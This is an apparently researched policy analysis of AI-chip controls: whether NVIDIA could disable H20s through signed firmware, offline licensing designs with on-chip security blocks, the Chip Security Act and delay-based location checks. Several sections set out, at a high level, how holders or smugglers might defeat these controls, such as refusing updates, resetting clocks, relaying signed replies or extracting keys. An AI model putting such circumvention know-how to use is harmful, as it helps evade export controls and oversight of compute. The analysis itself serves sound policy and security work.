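The argument that NVIDIA could disable an H20 after selling it has four premises:

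1. The chip accepts firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. NVIDIA can write firmware that refuses to work.
3. That firmware can reach the chip.
4. The holder installs it or can't refuse it.

If the first two premises are true, NVIDIA could sign disabling firmware. Showing that it could also use that firmware without the holder's consent requires all four premises.

There is good evidence that the H20 accepts firmware that NVIDIA signs. The H20 is a Hopper GPU, and Hopper's published start-up sequence has no step that requires the owner's signature. A new release must still suit the model and be recent enough to pass any rollback check, but NVIDIA controls both conditions. NVIDIA's signature might not be enough on a chip with Caliptra, where an owner whose keys are in the fuses can refuse to sign.

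NVIDIA can almost certainly write firmware that keeps a GPU from working. GSP-RM controls the whole GPU, so NVIDIA could release a version that never finishes starting the chip, slows it down, or blocks certain kinds of work. The mining limit shows that NVIDIA was willing to restrict a type of work on its own products, although it seems to have put that limit mainly in the driver.

Disabling only the H20s in China would be harder, because the firmware would have to recognise them. The H20 was made for China, so a firmware release could target that model. To stop particular chips, NVIDIA could include a list of their identities, but it would first have to know which chips to list, and it might not know where smuggled ones were.

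The weakest part of the argument is how firmware would reach a GPU after it is sold. NVIDIA has no documented way to send it directly, and someone with access to the server has to install it.

| Possible route | Who has to act | Would it work in an isolated data centre? |
|---|---|---|
| A new driver containing GSP firmware | Whoever installs drivers on the server | Only if someone brings the driver in |
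| An update to the board's firmware, through the host or the BMC | The server's operator | Only if someone brings the update in |
| A command that changes a setting | Software on the host or the BMC | Only with access to the server, and no published command turns off the chip |
| Firmware or hardware already there at delivery | NVIDIA, or someone who handles the chip before the buyer | Yes |

An operator who installs a driver to fix a security flaw has agreed to the update but has had no chance to refuse a function hidden inside it. NVIDIA could therefore use an update to disable chips in a data centre that installs every new release, without breaking into it. A delay between installation and shutdown would let the firmware spread to more servers before anyone noticed, but would also give people more time to find the hidden function.

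Operators who discovered the problem could try to reinstall an older driver. That would restore the GPU unless the new firmware had done something permanent, such as using Hopper's revocation fuses to block older releases. No public document shows whether the new firmware could block older releases of GSP-RM this way.

An operator who distrusts NVIDIA can refuse updates. The company can make this inconvenient by withholding security fixes or by requiring a newer driver for new software, but the GPU will keep running with the old files. Owners of the first RTX 3060s could do the same by keeping the driver that let them mine at full speed.

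If the operator refused to install the signed firmware, someone could still install it through a cyberattack on the server, but the signing key alone would not give them that access. Signed firmware might still be more useful to an intruder than cutting the power through the BMC if it made the damage last after the operator regained control.

NVIDIA can also obtain consent before delivery, as a condition of sale. In December 2026, The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* reported that the company would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool. A tracking tool doesn't disable a chip, but it is no longer optional in the way Reber described in 2025. If NVIDIA can require tracking software, it could presumably also require regular firmware updates by contract.

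### The isolated data centre

Suppose a company installs 10,000 H20s in a building with no outside network connection. It keeps copies of a working driver and board firmware and never replaces either with a newer version. NVIDIA then signs a release that disables the H20. The chips would accept the release, but they keep working because it never reaches them.

This protection weakens if the company later brings in a new driver on a disk. The company could test the driver on a few servers first, which would catch firmware that failed immediately but miss a shutdown set for six months later.

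Isolation offers little protection against a trigger that was already in the firmware when the chips arrived. It would block any message from NVIDIA that the trigger depended on, but the firmware could count starts or hours of use, or stop working on a certain date. If the firmware took the date from the host, the company using the chips could set the host's clock back. A count would need storage that survives a restart, such as fuses or memory on the GPU's board. The firmware could also stop working unless it received regular approval, as in some proposals for chips that need a licence, in which case isolation would cause the shutdown.

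For a data centre that never updates, the question is therefore whether a switch was there at delivery.

The same question arises for H200s that pass through the United States. Someone who handles a chip in transit can install firmware without the buyer's consent, but only if NVIDIA has signed the firmware or the signature check has a flaw. The buyer could reinstall the board firmware and check the chip's attestation, though that wouldn't rule out altered circuits or a hidden function in firmware that NVIDIA had signed.

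### Could closed firmware hide a trigger?

The main objection to NVIDIA's denial is that outsiders can't read enough of the firmware to verify it. Even without the source code, researchers with an unencrypted copy can look for instructions that check a date or a chip's identity. The search is slow, and a skilled programmer could disguise a kill switch's trigger as an ordinary bug.

Encryption prevents even this kind of search. NVIDIA hasn't said which of Hopper's firmware images are encrypted, so researchers can't know in advance how much of an H20's firmware they can inspect. Encryption also has legitimate uses, so finding it isn't evidence of a trigger.

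NVIDIA replied that a hidden switch would endanger both its customers and the company. Reber pointed to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed and the government introduced in 1993. It was designed to give the government access to the messages it encrypted. According to CPO Magazine, a 1994 research paper showed that a 16-bit check protected this access. With only 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible values, users could find a working one by trial and error and then keep encrypting their messages without giving the government access.

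The Clipper Chip is good evidence that customers avoid a backdoor they know about, since few adopted the chip. It is weaker evidence about hackers, because the chip's flaw helped its own users escape the government's control. It also can't show that companies never install secret backdoors, since the government had announced this one.

The case of Dual EC, a component that generates random numbers, is closer to the CAC's concern. According to CPO Magazine, documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million to include Dual EC in its products on behalf of the National Security Agency. In 2015, investigators found that hackers had turned Dual EC in a line of firewalls into their own spying tool. The case supports Reber's warning that others can take over a backdoor. It also suggests that a company may install one despite the risk to its reputation.

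Chinese experts and Reber agree that NVIDIA has much to lose if anyone finds a kill switch. The experts, quoted by Ma (2025) in *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks*, said that backdoor risks, "if validated", would deal a huge blow to its business worldwide. But the threat of discovery deters a company from adding a switch only if discovery is likely, and encryption makes it less likely. Commercial risk also matters less if a government orders the company to add the switch and keep it secret.

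Reber's security argument also applies partly to NVIDIA's existing system. He objected to kill switches because they create a "single point of failure", but the private key for signing firmware is already one. A thief with that key would still have to install disabling firmware on each server, an obstacle that a remote kill switch would remove.

### What an inspection could establish

The CAC asked NVIDIA for proof, but proving that a kill switch doesn't exist is much harder than proving that one does. One working demonstration on an unmodified H20 would disprove Reber's denial, but inspectors could confirm it only by ruling out every possible trigger in the firmware and the circuits.

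| Inspection | What it could find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a server's network traffic | Unexplained messages to or from the server | A trigger that needs no message or is still waiting for one |
| Running chips in isolation with different dates | A shutdown caused by the conditions in the test | A shutdown caused by anything else |
| Reading unencrypted firmware | Suspicious code in the readable images | Encrypted images, the boot ROM and the circuits |
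| Reviewing the source code and rebuilding the firmware | Suspicious code in that release | Later releases, the boot ROM and the circuits |
| Opening a chip | Circuits that differ from the design | Changes in other chips |

Outsiders can do the first two inspections without NVIDIA's help, but these are the least conclusive. Reviewing the source code would reveal the most about the firmware. Inspectors could then build the firmware and compare its hash with the chip's attestation, as Caliptra's customers can, but NVIDIA would have to give them the source code, the build tools and any decryption keys.

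Opening chips raises a sampling problem. If NVIDIA had put a switch in the H20's design, every chip would contain it, and inspectors who knew what to look for might need only one. If someone had altered a small share of the chips in transit, inspectors could easily pick only unaltered ones. For a large shipment in which a fraction *p* of the chips has been altered, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is about

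(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of the chips are altered and inspectors open 100, the chance that they find no altered chip is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. Opening the chips would also destroy 100 expensive GPUs.

Without NVIDIA's cooperation, nobody outside the company can confirm Reber's denial. An H20 with no switch and an H20 with a dormant one could behave identically in every test until something triggered the switch. NVIDIA could let Chinese inspectors review its source code, but they would have to repeat the review for each new release. An operator who wanted to run only reviewed firmware would have to wait for each review to finish before installing security fixes.

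## Proposals to make chips stop without a valid licence

Some researchers propose chips that stop working unless they keep receiving licences. A licence is a small signed file that allows one chip a certain amount of computing. The researchers call the scheme offline licensing because the chip can check a licence without a live connection, so someone can bring the file in on a disk. A kill switch in the H20 would have needed a message or a hidden trigger to turn the chip off, whereas a licensed chip would stop when its licences ran out, even if it were in an unknown place with no network.

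### From issue to renewal

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a deliberately minimal version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips with a firmware update. It has five steps:

1. **Issue.** The chips' owner sends their device IDs to a regulator, by email or through a website. If the regulator approves, it writes a licence for each chip and signs it with its private key.
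2. **Delivery.** The manufacturer can pass on the licences from its existing servers, but it can't create any without the regulator's key.
3. **Checking.** After secure boot, the chip looks for a licence with its own device ID, a higher licence number than any it has used, a reasonable allowance and a valid signature. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer's signature on the firmware also protects that key.
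4. **Counting down.** The chip records the licence number as used, adds the allowance to a meter and subtracts from it while running.
5. **Renewal.** When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence in its memory. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.

The meter counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use. It could instead count arithmetic operations, energy or data sent to memory. The firmware doesn't have to judge what kind of program is running, so Petrie expected licensing to be simpler to build than NVIDIA's mining limit, and estimated three months for a prototype and six for a sturdier version.

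Some chips already have functions that customers must buy a licence to unlock. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel On Demand as an example. Intel's customers want their chips to keep working with Intel's products and support, so they have a reason not to bypass the lock, but offline licensing also has to work against smugglers.

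### Why the chip needs three protections

The scheme fails if the holder can run firmware without the licence check, so the chip must verify the manufacturer's signature on its firmware. It must also refuse older releases, which are validly signed but contain no licence check. On a chip already in use, someone has to raise the minimum version it accepts when installing the new firmware. Petrie suggests that owners prove through attestation that they have done this.

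The third protection is secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power and which the holder can't rewrite. The chip uses it to record which licences it has used. If the holder could restore an earlier state of that memory, they could reuse a single licence indefinitely.

Fuses would be suitable, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one fuse, monthly licences need 60 fuses over five years and daily licences need more than 1,800. The chip loses any remaining allowance when it powers down, so restarts use up fuses too. A chip without such memory could generate a random number at each start and wait for the regulator to sign it, but it couldn't restart without reaching the regulator.

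According to Petrie, public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three protections. The evidence is a short passage in NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 NVL, one version of the card. The passage describes a CEC device, the external controller on some boards, that authenticates the GPU's firmware memory and provides rollback protection and key revocation.

The claim is strongest for firmware verification, which the FSP also performs inside the GPU. The brief documents rollback protection only for firmware stored on the board. Code that counts cycles while the GPU runs would probably belong in GSP-RM, which comes with the driver. No public document shows that an H100 rejects old releases of GSP-RM.

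The H100's secure memory is inferred from its rollback protection, which requires a chip to store its minimum firmware version somewhere. That could be in the external controller rather than the GPU. Petrie acknowledges that nobody outside NVIDIA knows how much space is free. The H100 may therefore be able to support offline licensing, but the brief doesn't establish that it can.

The meter is another weak point. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that firmware interfaces give access to the H100's existing performance counters, which NVIDIA designed for debugging, not to resist a hostile owner.

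### Ten thousand chips with 30-day licences

Suppose a company runs 10,000 accelerators on 30-day licences. The numbers in this example, including the costs below, are illustrative. At 1.5 billion clock cycles a second, 30 days of continuous use come to

30 × 86,400 × 1.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> ≈ 3.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles

The ninth licence for one of the chips might look like this:

| Field | Value | What the chip checks |
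|---|---|---|
| Device ID | 004217 | It is the chip's own ID |
| Licence number | 9 | It is higher than the last one used, 8 |
| Allowance | 3.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles | The amount is reasonable |
| Signature | Made with the regulator's private key | It matches the other fields and the public key in the firmware |

The regulator signs about 120,000 of these licence files a year. A computer can do the signing easily, but deciding whether the company should still have them takes more work.

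If the regulator's service fails, the chips keep working until their allowances run out. If the company renewed every licence 20 days before the failure, all 10,000 chips stop ten days after it. If it spread the renewals evenly over the month, about 333 chips stop each day. A spare licence stored in each chip adds another 30 days.

If chips lose power while the regulator's service is down, they also lose their remaining allowances. Chips with a spare licence can restart, but the others stay off until the service returns.

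The same spare licences would delay an emergency shutdown. A chip with a full allowance and one spare could keep working for 60 days after the regulator decided to stop it. Petrie suggests that the regulator prevent hoarding by asking for attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. Shorter licences would let the regulator stop chips sooner, but would leave less time to repair a fault.

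### What it costs to defeat the scheme

An attacker pays some costs once and others for every chip. If *F* is the cost of developing a method and *v* is the cost of applying it to one chip, unlocking *n* chips costs

*C* = *F* + *n* × *v*

| Attack | Fixed cost *F* | Cost per chip *v* | Total for one chip | Total for 10,000 chips | Average over 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a bug in the firmware | $5 million | $1 | About $5 million | $5.01 million | $501 |
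| Physically altering each chip | $5 million | $5,000 | About $5 million | $55 million | $5,500 |

For one chip, the two attacks cost almost the same. For 10,000, the physical attack costs eleven times as much, because the fixed cost is then only $500 a chip. If an unlocked chip is worth $30,000 to the attacker, even the physical attack is profitable at this scale unless the scheme's designers raise *v* above $29,500. An attack that destroyed one chip in ten would cost the attacker another $3,000, on average, for each chip attempted.

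Petrie therefore prioritizes stopping attacks that someone could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips, and accepts that an expert with expensive equipment might unlock a few.

### Thousands of checks instead of one

In the firmware design, a single check enables or disables the whole chip, so an attacker has to defeat only that check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread among the chip's arithmetic circuits. Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as addition or data routing.

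Every block has its own allowance, which starts at zero when the power comes on. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, which the chip's owner passes to the authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce. The block verifies the licence with a public key built into its circuits and raises its allowance, then lowers it by one for each operation. When the allowance is zero, the block stops doing its part of the work, and the chip's calculations fail.

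An ordinary microcontroller, such as one of the RISC-V cores on NVIDIA's chips, could carry the nonces and licences. It wouldn't need special protection, because the blocks reject any licence without a valid signature. The main design also stores no secret on the chip for an attacker to extract.

Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would then use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks the estimate is tight once designers add protection against induced faults and against attackers who measure a circuit's power use. But blocks five times as large would still use about 2.5% of the H100's transistors, so size alone is unlikely to rule out the design.

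The benefit comes from repetition. Suppose an attacker can bypass any one block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time. If the attempts are independent and the attacker has to bypass all 10,000 blocks, the chance of success is

0.999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.000045

or about one in 22,000. The calculation no longer holds if all the blocks share a design flaw, because one discovery could then defeat them all. Petrie therefore recommends several kinds of block on each chip, including some that don't use public-key cryptography and some that don't need random numbers. An auditor would also have to confirm that no useful part of the chip can work without passing through a block.

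Fresh nonces make hoarding much harder, since nobody can sign a licence for a number that a block hasn't generated yet. They also make power cuts more serious, because in the 10,000-chip example, stored spares would be useless after a restart and every chip would have to send out new nonces before doing any work. Petrie puts the nonces at about 10 kilobytes per chip, although 10,000 blocks with 128-bit nonces would produce 160 kilobytes. Operators of isolated data centres might object to sending out even a small file that they can't interpret, because it could contain leaked data.

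A firmware update can't add circuits, so this design works only for future chips. Ansari classes it as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

### Chips already sold

Only the firmware design can work on chips that people already own, but the owners have to install it. An operator who would refuse firmware that disables an H20 has the same reason to refuse firmware that requires a licence.

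Petrie suggests that governments require the update by law or, failing that, make it a condition for easier approval of future chip purchases. Manufacturers could also make it a condition of the warranty. These measures might persuade a cloud company that plans to buy more chips, but they give smugglers little reason to comply, because smugglers have no warranty and don't apply for approval.

Once a chip has licensing firmware, its owner will find it harder to refuse further updates. In *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches*, an online discussion, one participant asks why an owner wouldn't keep old, faulty firmware and run the GPUs in a bunker. Another replies that the authoriser could refuse to sign licences for a chip until its owner proved that the chip had the latest version. The manufacturer and regulator have no such way to make owners of the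 H20 install new firmware.

Delay makes the problem larger because, as O'Gara and colleagues (including Petrie) point out, manufacturers keep making chips without such controls. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

### Physical attack and the problem of noticing it

The holder of a licensed chip can open it, and the H100's existing protections weren't designed to withstand this. Ansari divides possible attackers into three groups. Companies trying to avoid costs would mostly look for software flaws. Well-funded groups could physically attack selected chips. States could alter a chip's circuits, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari is more worried about a state inserting a weakness during design or manufacture.

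That reasoning is convincing for delicate work on individual circuits, but other physical attacks may be faster. The TEE.fail attack reportedly took three minutes, though it wouldn't bypass a licence check. The main adversary Petrie considers in 2025 is a secret project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. If it unlocked exactly 10,000, it could spend $100,000 on each, more than three times the value in the cost example. An attacker with that much money might do better to buy chips without a lock.

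A chip could also disable itself if tampered with. The *flex HEGs memo (2024)*, which proposes chips that enforce rules on their own use, calls it essential that bypassing the check leaves the device permanently inoperable.

It is hard to know when a chip should destroy itself. The opening post in the online discussion gives the example of a data centre whose cooling fails. If the chips treat heat as a sign of attack, they might destroy themselves. An attacker could then sabotage the cooling repeatedly until the company gave up on the protection. Less sensitive detectors would cause fewer false alarms but leave attackers more room to experiment. Maintenance is also a problem, because a technician needs a permitted way to open the equipment, and the mechanism that grants permission can break.

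One of the replies favours putting many checks inside the GPU, much as Petrie does. Another approach is to require only that tampering leave evidence. CNAS (2024), a US think tank, considers this relatively feasible and thinks it could be sufficient where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. If a company had altered half of its 10,000 chips, an inspector who examined ten at random would have only about a one in a thousand chance of finding no altered chips. Inspectors could also find that chips were missing, and the regulator could then stop issuing licences for the missing chips.

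Inspection works only if inspectors have access to the chips and tampering leaves a visible trace. It could work in a data centre that several parties monitor, but it is of little use against someone who has hidden the chips and already removed the lock.

### Who holds the licensing key

Anyone who steals the regulator's private key can sign licences for every chip that trusts it. In the cost formula, the theft is almost entirely a fixed cost, so attacking more chips adds little to the total. The firmware design must also protect the manufacturer's signing key, because a thief could use it to approve firmware that has no licence check.

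Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, for example two-thirds of an approved group. With nine regulators, a thief would need six keys to forge a licence, and regulators could still issue licences if three keys were lost. But any four regulators could stop all the chips by refusing to sign.

If the private key is stolen in the firmware design, the manufacturer can issue a release containing a new public key, though anyone using forged licences would refuse to install it. In the 2025 design, the public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can replace it. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage to one batch.

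Destroying the keys would be as serious as stealing them. If every copy disappeared, the chips would use up their last allowances and never work again. Backups in several places reduce this risk, but each is another copy that someone could steal.

A lawful keyholder could also misuse the key. A government might withhold licences from a foreign company during a trade dispute, or from a critic at home. O'Gara and colleagues warn that too much central control over chips could restrict legitimate business and personal freedom. NVIDIA's argument that a kill switch creates a single point of failure applies here too, even though the scheme would not be secret.

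Requiring approval from several governments would make it harder for one of them to abuse the key, but it would not satisfy a country without a vote. Ansari reports that researchers have proposed shared control but haven't designed it in detail. Ansari also considers remote disabling politically speculative because many states would see it as a threat to their sovereignty. Petrie would also keep the decision away from chipmakers because they might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity.

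### Hospitals and other services that can't stop

If a hospital used licensed chips to analyse medical scans, a network fault that made its licences lapse would stop the analysis even though the hospital had done nothing wrong. O'Gara and colleagues expect successful attacks on computing infrastructure to cause significant harm if AI runs essential services. Licensing would give attackers another target, because they could stop the chips by blocking the delivery of licences.

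Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery in an emergency. This would probably cover most network faults, but not one combined with a power cut, because the security blocks lose their allowances as soon as they lose power. The hospital would therefore also need reliable backup power for its chips.

A chip could slow down instead of stopping. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance. If the hospital's software normally took two seconds to analyse a scan, it would take 200 seconds without a licence. That might be tolerable for routine work but not in an emergency department with many patients.

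Exempting hospitals would create a supply of unlocked chips that thieves would want. It would also do little to help hospitals that rent computing from a cloud company, because the chips they use may also serve other customers.

Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the security blocks could make the licence check fail and prevent legitimate use, but expects the usual circuit-testing methods to reduce the risk. If testing missed a flaw, the manufacturer couldn't replace the faulty circuits with an update.

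### Foster's plan for a licensing law

Bill Foster, the US congressman who described NVIDIA's private comments on location tracking, told MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026 that he intended to introduce a bill in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs. The licence check would take place before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

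The plan goes further than the Chip Security Act, a location-tracking bill that Foster cosponsors. NVIDIA's private comments don't show that the company considers licensing feasible.

Reports differ on what the licence would control. Newsroom America and Infobae describe a check before the chip connects, while ynet reports that the chip would need an active licence to run at all. A check only on connections might not affect a chip in an isolated data centre. Both of Petrie's designs would stop such a chip once its allowance ran out.

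Foster's party won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. That should improve the bill's chances of a hearing, but to become law the bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Industry executives already say that compulsory tracking would discourage export deals, and they would probably object more strongly to chips that stop without a licence.

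It is unclear who would issue the licences, how long they would last or whether the bill would cover chips already sold. If Congress wanted the requirement to take effect soon, manufacturers would have to rely on firmware, because chips with embedded security blocks would take years to design and produce.

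## The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's location checks

The Chip Security Act, the US bill closest to becoming law in December 2026, is meant to reveal when someone has smuggled an exported AI chip to China or another country under a US arms embargo. It wouldn't require chips to have a licence. Policy researcher Erich Grunewald describes the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of GPUs and others 10,000.

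### Progress through Congress

Members of both chambers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. By November, the Senate had added the Act to its version of the annual defence bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported.

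The two chambers then had to agree on a single defence bill. On 4 December 2026, Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, had agreed the day before to include the Act. Her sources described only "minimal changes" to it and expected the full defence bill within days. Congress had not yet passed the bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

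### What the Act would require

On 28 June, Representative Bill Huizenga (2026) set out the full requirements in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a proposed addition to the House's defence bill. The final wording may differ.

Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department would have one year from enactment to issue a rule for AI chips designed or marketed for data centres. Each chip sent abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted it. The rule would also apply when a chip changes hands within a foreign country. It would apparently not cover a chip that was already abroad and stayed with the same holder.

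Despite the name, the mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. Commerce could accept any of these:

- regular audits or inventories at the data centre
- regular statements from a trusted company, normally one with US headquarters, that it still controls all its chips
- location checks that measure how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return
- any other method that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

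The bill calls the company statements "attestations", but a person, not the chip, makes them. Commerce could require different methods in different regions or from different companies. If it accepted audits everywhere, exported chips would need no new firmware. Eastland describes the version in the December negotiations as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so that version seems to have kept this choice.

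*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that data centre audits need to be random or at very short notice, or a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. The bill requires neither, though Commerce could add such a condition.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost the government about $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

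### Whether the Act allows a kill switch

Huizenga's text specifies that it doesn't direct Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would restrict a chip outside a permitted area. The text also doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

The Act therefore doesn't require a kill switch, but it doesn't clearly forbid one either. A kill switch wouldn't meet the main requirement, because it doesn't show where a chip is. However, Commerce would later have to study possible improvements, including any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and could then make some of them compulsory. A future administration might argue that this covers disabling a smuggled chip. Chipmakers could reply that Congress added the clause to keep kill switches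 out. The Act also leaves Commerce's other export-control powers unchanged, and a manufacturer could still choose to add a kill switch.

The original *Chip Security Act* came closer to endorsing a feature that disables chips. It would have had the Commerce Department study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include slowing them down or turning them off (Cotton, 2025). *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the draft as prohibiting features that disable a chip "without due process", but the bill's text contains no such prohibition.

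| | Introduced in May 2025 | Huizenga's text of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Reports to Commerce | Exporters must report credible evidence of diversion or tampering | The rule may require a report when a check can't rule out diversion |
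| Study of further mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years |
| Result of that study | Commerce must require the mechanisms it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Disabling a chip | Part of the study | Not directed by anything in the Act |
| Waiver | None | Available, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

The bill softened gradually. A draft from August 2025 (House Rules Committee, 2025) already had the one-year deadline but still required location verification. Between March and June 2026, the reporting rule went from compulsory to optional, judging by the committee text that Rehman quotes. To use the waiver, Commerce would have to find, among other things, that the requirements placed an undue burden on US competitiveness, which NVIDIA would presumably be the first company to argue.

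### Measuring distance by delay

Location checks are the only method on the Act's list that depends on the chip's own keys and firmware. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance. If *t* is the time for the round trip and *v* is the signal's speed, the distance *d* satisfies

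*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 10 ms places the chip within 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km of the landmark. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would use 1,500 km.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and a GPU should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. On an ideal line, the reply could arrive in little more than 3 ms. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 ms over fibre, or about 17 ms by radio. A reply that arrives within 10 ms rules out Shenzhen in either case.

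A slow reply shows much less about the GPU's location, because cables rarely follow a straight line and busy networks add delay. If the GPU in Kuala Lumpur took 30 ms to answer, the limit would rise to 3,000 km. The check could no longer rule out Shenzhen, but it wouldn't show that the GPU was there. Each millisecond the GPU spends preparing its answer also adds 100 km to the limit.

Landmarks therefore need to be fairly close to the data centres. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, estimates that the world would need 100 to 500 of them at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Transformer points out that some landmarks might not need new equipment, since a demonstration with H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. Satellite positioning would be a poor substitute because its signals can be faked and don't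 reliably get through a data centre's walls.

Critics cited by CSIS argue that smugglers could defeat the check with VPNs, proxies or artificial delays. These tricks work well against a system that guesses location from an internet address, but less well against a timed check. A proxy in Malaysia that forwards each message to a GPU in China adds to the delay, and an artificial delay only makes the GPU look farther away. Someone who controls the network could use delays to make many checks inconclusive, but couldn't make a distant GPU seem near.

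### Why the chip has to sign its reply

Timing alone locates only the device that replies. A smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to reply on behalf of GPUs already in China. The chip has to sign each reply with a key that only it holds, as the H100 does for attestation. The landmark's message must also contain a nonce, so that the smuggler can't replay answers recorded before moving the GPU.

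A valid, fast reply shows that something holding the chip's key is nearby, but not who is using the chip. CSIS notes that an American university or a Chinese military contractor could use a GPU in Singapore without moving it.

### When a chip doesn't answer

A smuggler's simplest response to a location check is to disconnect the chip. The chip then stops replying, but chips also fail to reply for many innocent reasons. CSIS points out that some data centres have no outside connection and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. Suppose a company has switched off 200 of its 10,000 GPUs for repairs, and thieves have taken another 20. None of the 220 will reply, and the check can't show which ones were stolen.

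When a chip doesn't reply to a location check, somebody has to ask the company for an explanation or visit the building. Huizenga's text allows for this by having Commerce give companies reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before they must report a failure. A missing reply doesn't stop the chip, whereas a missing licence would under Petrie's proposals.

The location check is still useful because a GPU that hides its location by not responding has to stay unresponsive. A company can easily explain why a GPU was off for a week, but after six months an inspector could ask to see it. This works only if Commerce has enough inspectors and can enter the building. CSIS doubts that the department's export-control bureau has enough staff, and would rather strengthen the bureau than depend on tracking.

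### Stolen keys and GPU fingerprints

If someone extracts a GPU's key, the computer in Kuala Lumpur can sign the replies itself. The landmark receives fast, valid answers while the GPU works in China. No change to the timing check can detect this. If the GPU and the computer both answered, the manufacturer might notice the theft and revoke the key, so a careful smuggler would keep the GPU offline.

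Every GPU has its own key, so the scheme's security depends on how much it costs to extract each one. TEE.fail recovered keys only from CPUs, but it shows that physical access can expose keys.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by a hardware fingerprint, as Alpay and Alpay do, instead of by a key. A thief who copied the key would still lack the hardware that produces the fingerprint.

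Their prototype recognised GPUs it had already measured with up to 100% accuracy, but only in "small-scale tests". That accuracy may not hold for larger groups, which contain far more pairs that could be confused. Ten GPUs form 45 pairs, while 100,000 form about five billion. If one pair in a million looked alike, a test of ten GPUs would almost certainly miss the problem, but a group of 100,000 would contain about 5,000 such pairs. A fingerprint would also have to be difficult for software to imitate, or a smuggler could record it once and have another computer reproduce it.

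### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that combines signed identity with signal delays. In December 2025, TRT World described it as optional software that data centre operators install to monitor the health, integrity and inventory of their GPUs. An NVIDIA official said that it used the GPUs' confidential computing functions and estimated the GPUs' location from delays in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA planned to support Blackwell first and was looking for ways to include Hopper and Ampere.

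The software runs on the host, so the operator can remove it or block its connection. Attestation makes it hard for an operator to report a nonexistent GPU or pass off one GPU model as another, but it can't force the operator to run the software. The published descriptions don't mention a way to turn off a GPU through Fleet Intelligence.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require some specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool will verify which chips these providers have and where they are, for audits by the Commerce Department. NVIDIA will also check customers' sites after delivery. It said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but that figure doesn't show how many are abroad.

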